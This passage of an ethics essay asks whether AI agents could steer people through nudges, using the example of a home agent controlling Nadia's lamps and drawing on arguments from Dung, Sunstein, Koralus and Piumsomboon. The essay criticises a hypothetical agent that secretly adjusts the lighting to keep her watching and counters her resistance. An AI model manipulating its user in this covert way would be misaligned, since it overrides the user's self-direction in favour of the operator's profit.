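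The evidence only partly supports the idea that AI agents could steer people by nudging them. Nudges appear to have weak effects on average, which makes total control by nudging harder to believe, although an agent that learns from each person could be more effective.

The ethical problem remains even if the influence is weak. Dung argues that when a nudge is less effective, its benefits shrink but many of the objections to it don't. Secrecy, for example, is just as objectionable if the secret nudge rarely works. Dung's argument is mostly about governments nudging people for their own good, and it applies even more strongly to an operator that nudges them for its own profit.

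Sunstein's point about inevitability is right for the lamps in one sense, since the room has to have some level of light. But accepting that doesn't commit anyone to accepting a setting that adapts to get a result. If an agent adjusts a lamp each evening to keep Nadia watching, the light changes whenever she starts to resist, unlike a lamp that stays where she left it. The two differ in this way even on a night when both are at 30%.

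Koralus's remedy is a Socratic AI system that asks questions to help people think. That could help Nadia decide what she wants from her evenings, and the experiments on working out preferences suggest it might also weaken unwanted defaults. But running a home this way would be exhausting. She connected the agent so that she could stop thinking about lamps, and being questioned about them at 9:40 every night would take away most of the benefit. A conversation every few months about what the evenings are for, followed by an agent that keeps to her answer, would preserve more of her self-direction and require an amount of effort she might accept. Piumsomboon concedes that even this would not be neutral, because whoever designs the conversation decides which influences she sees.
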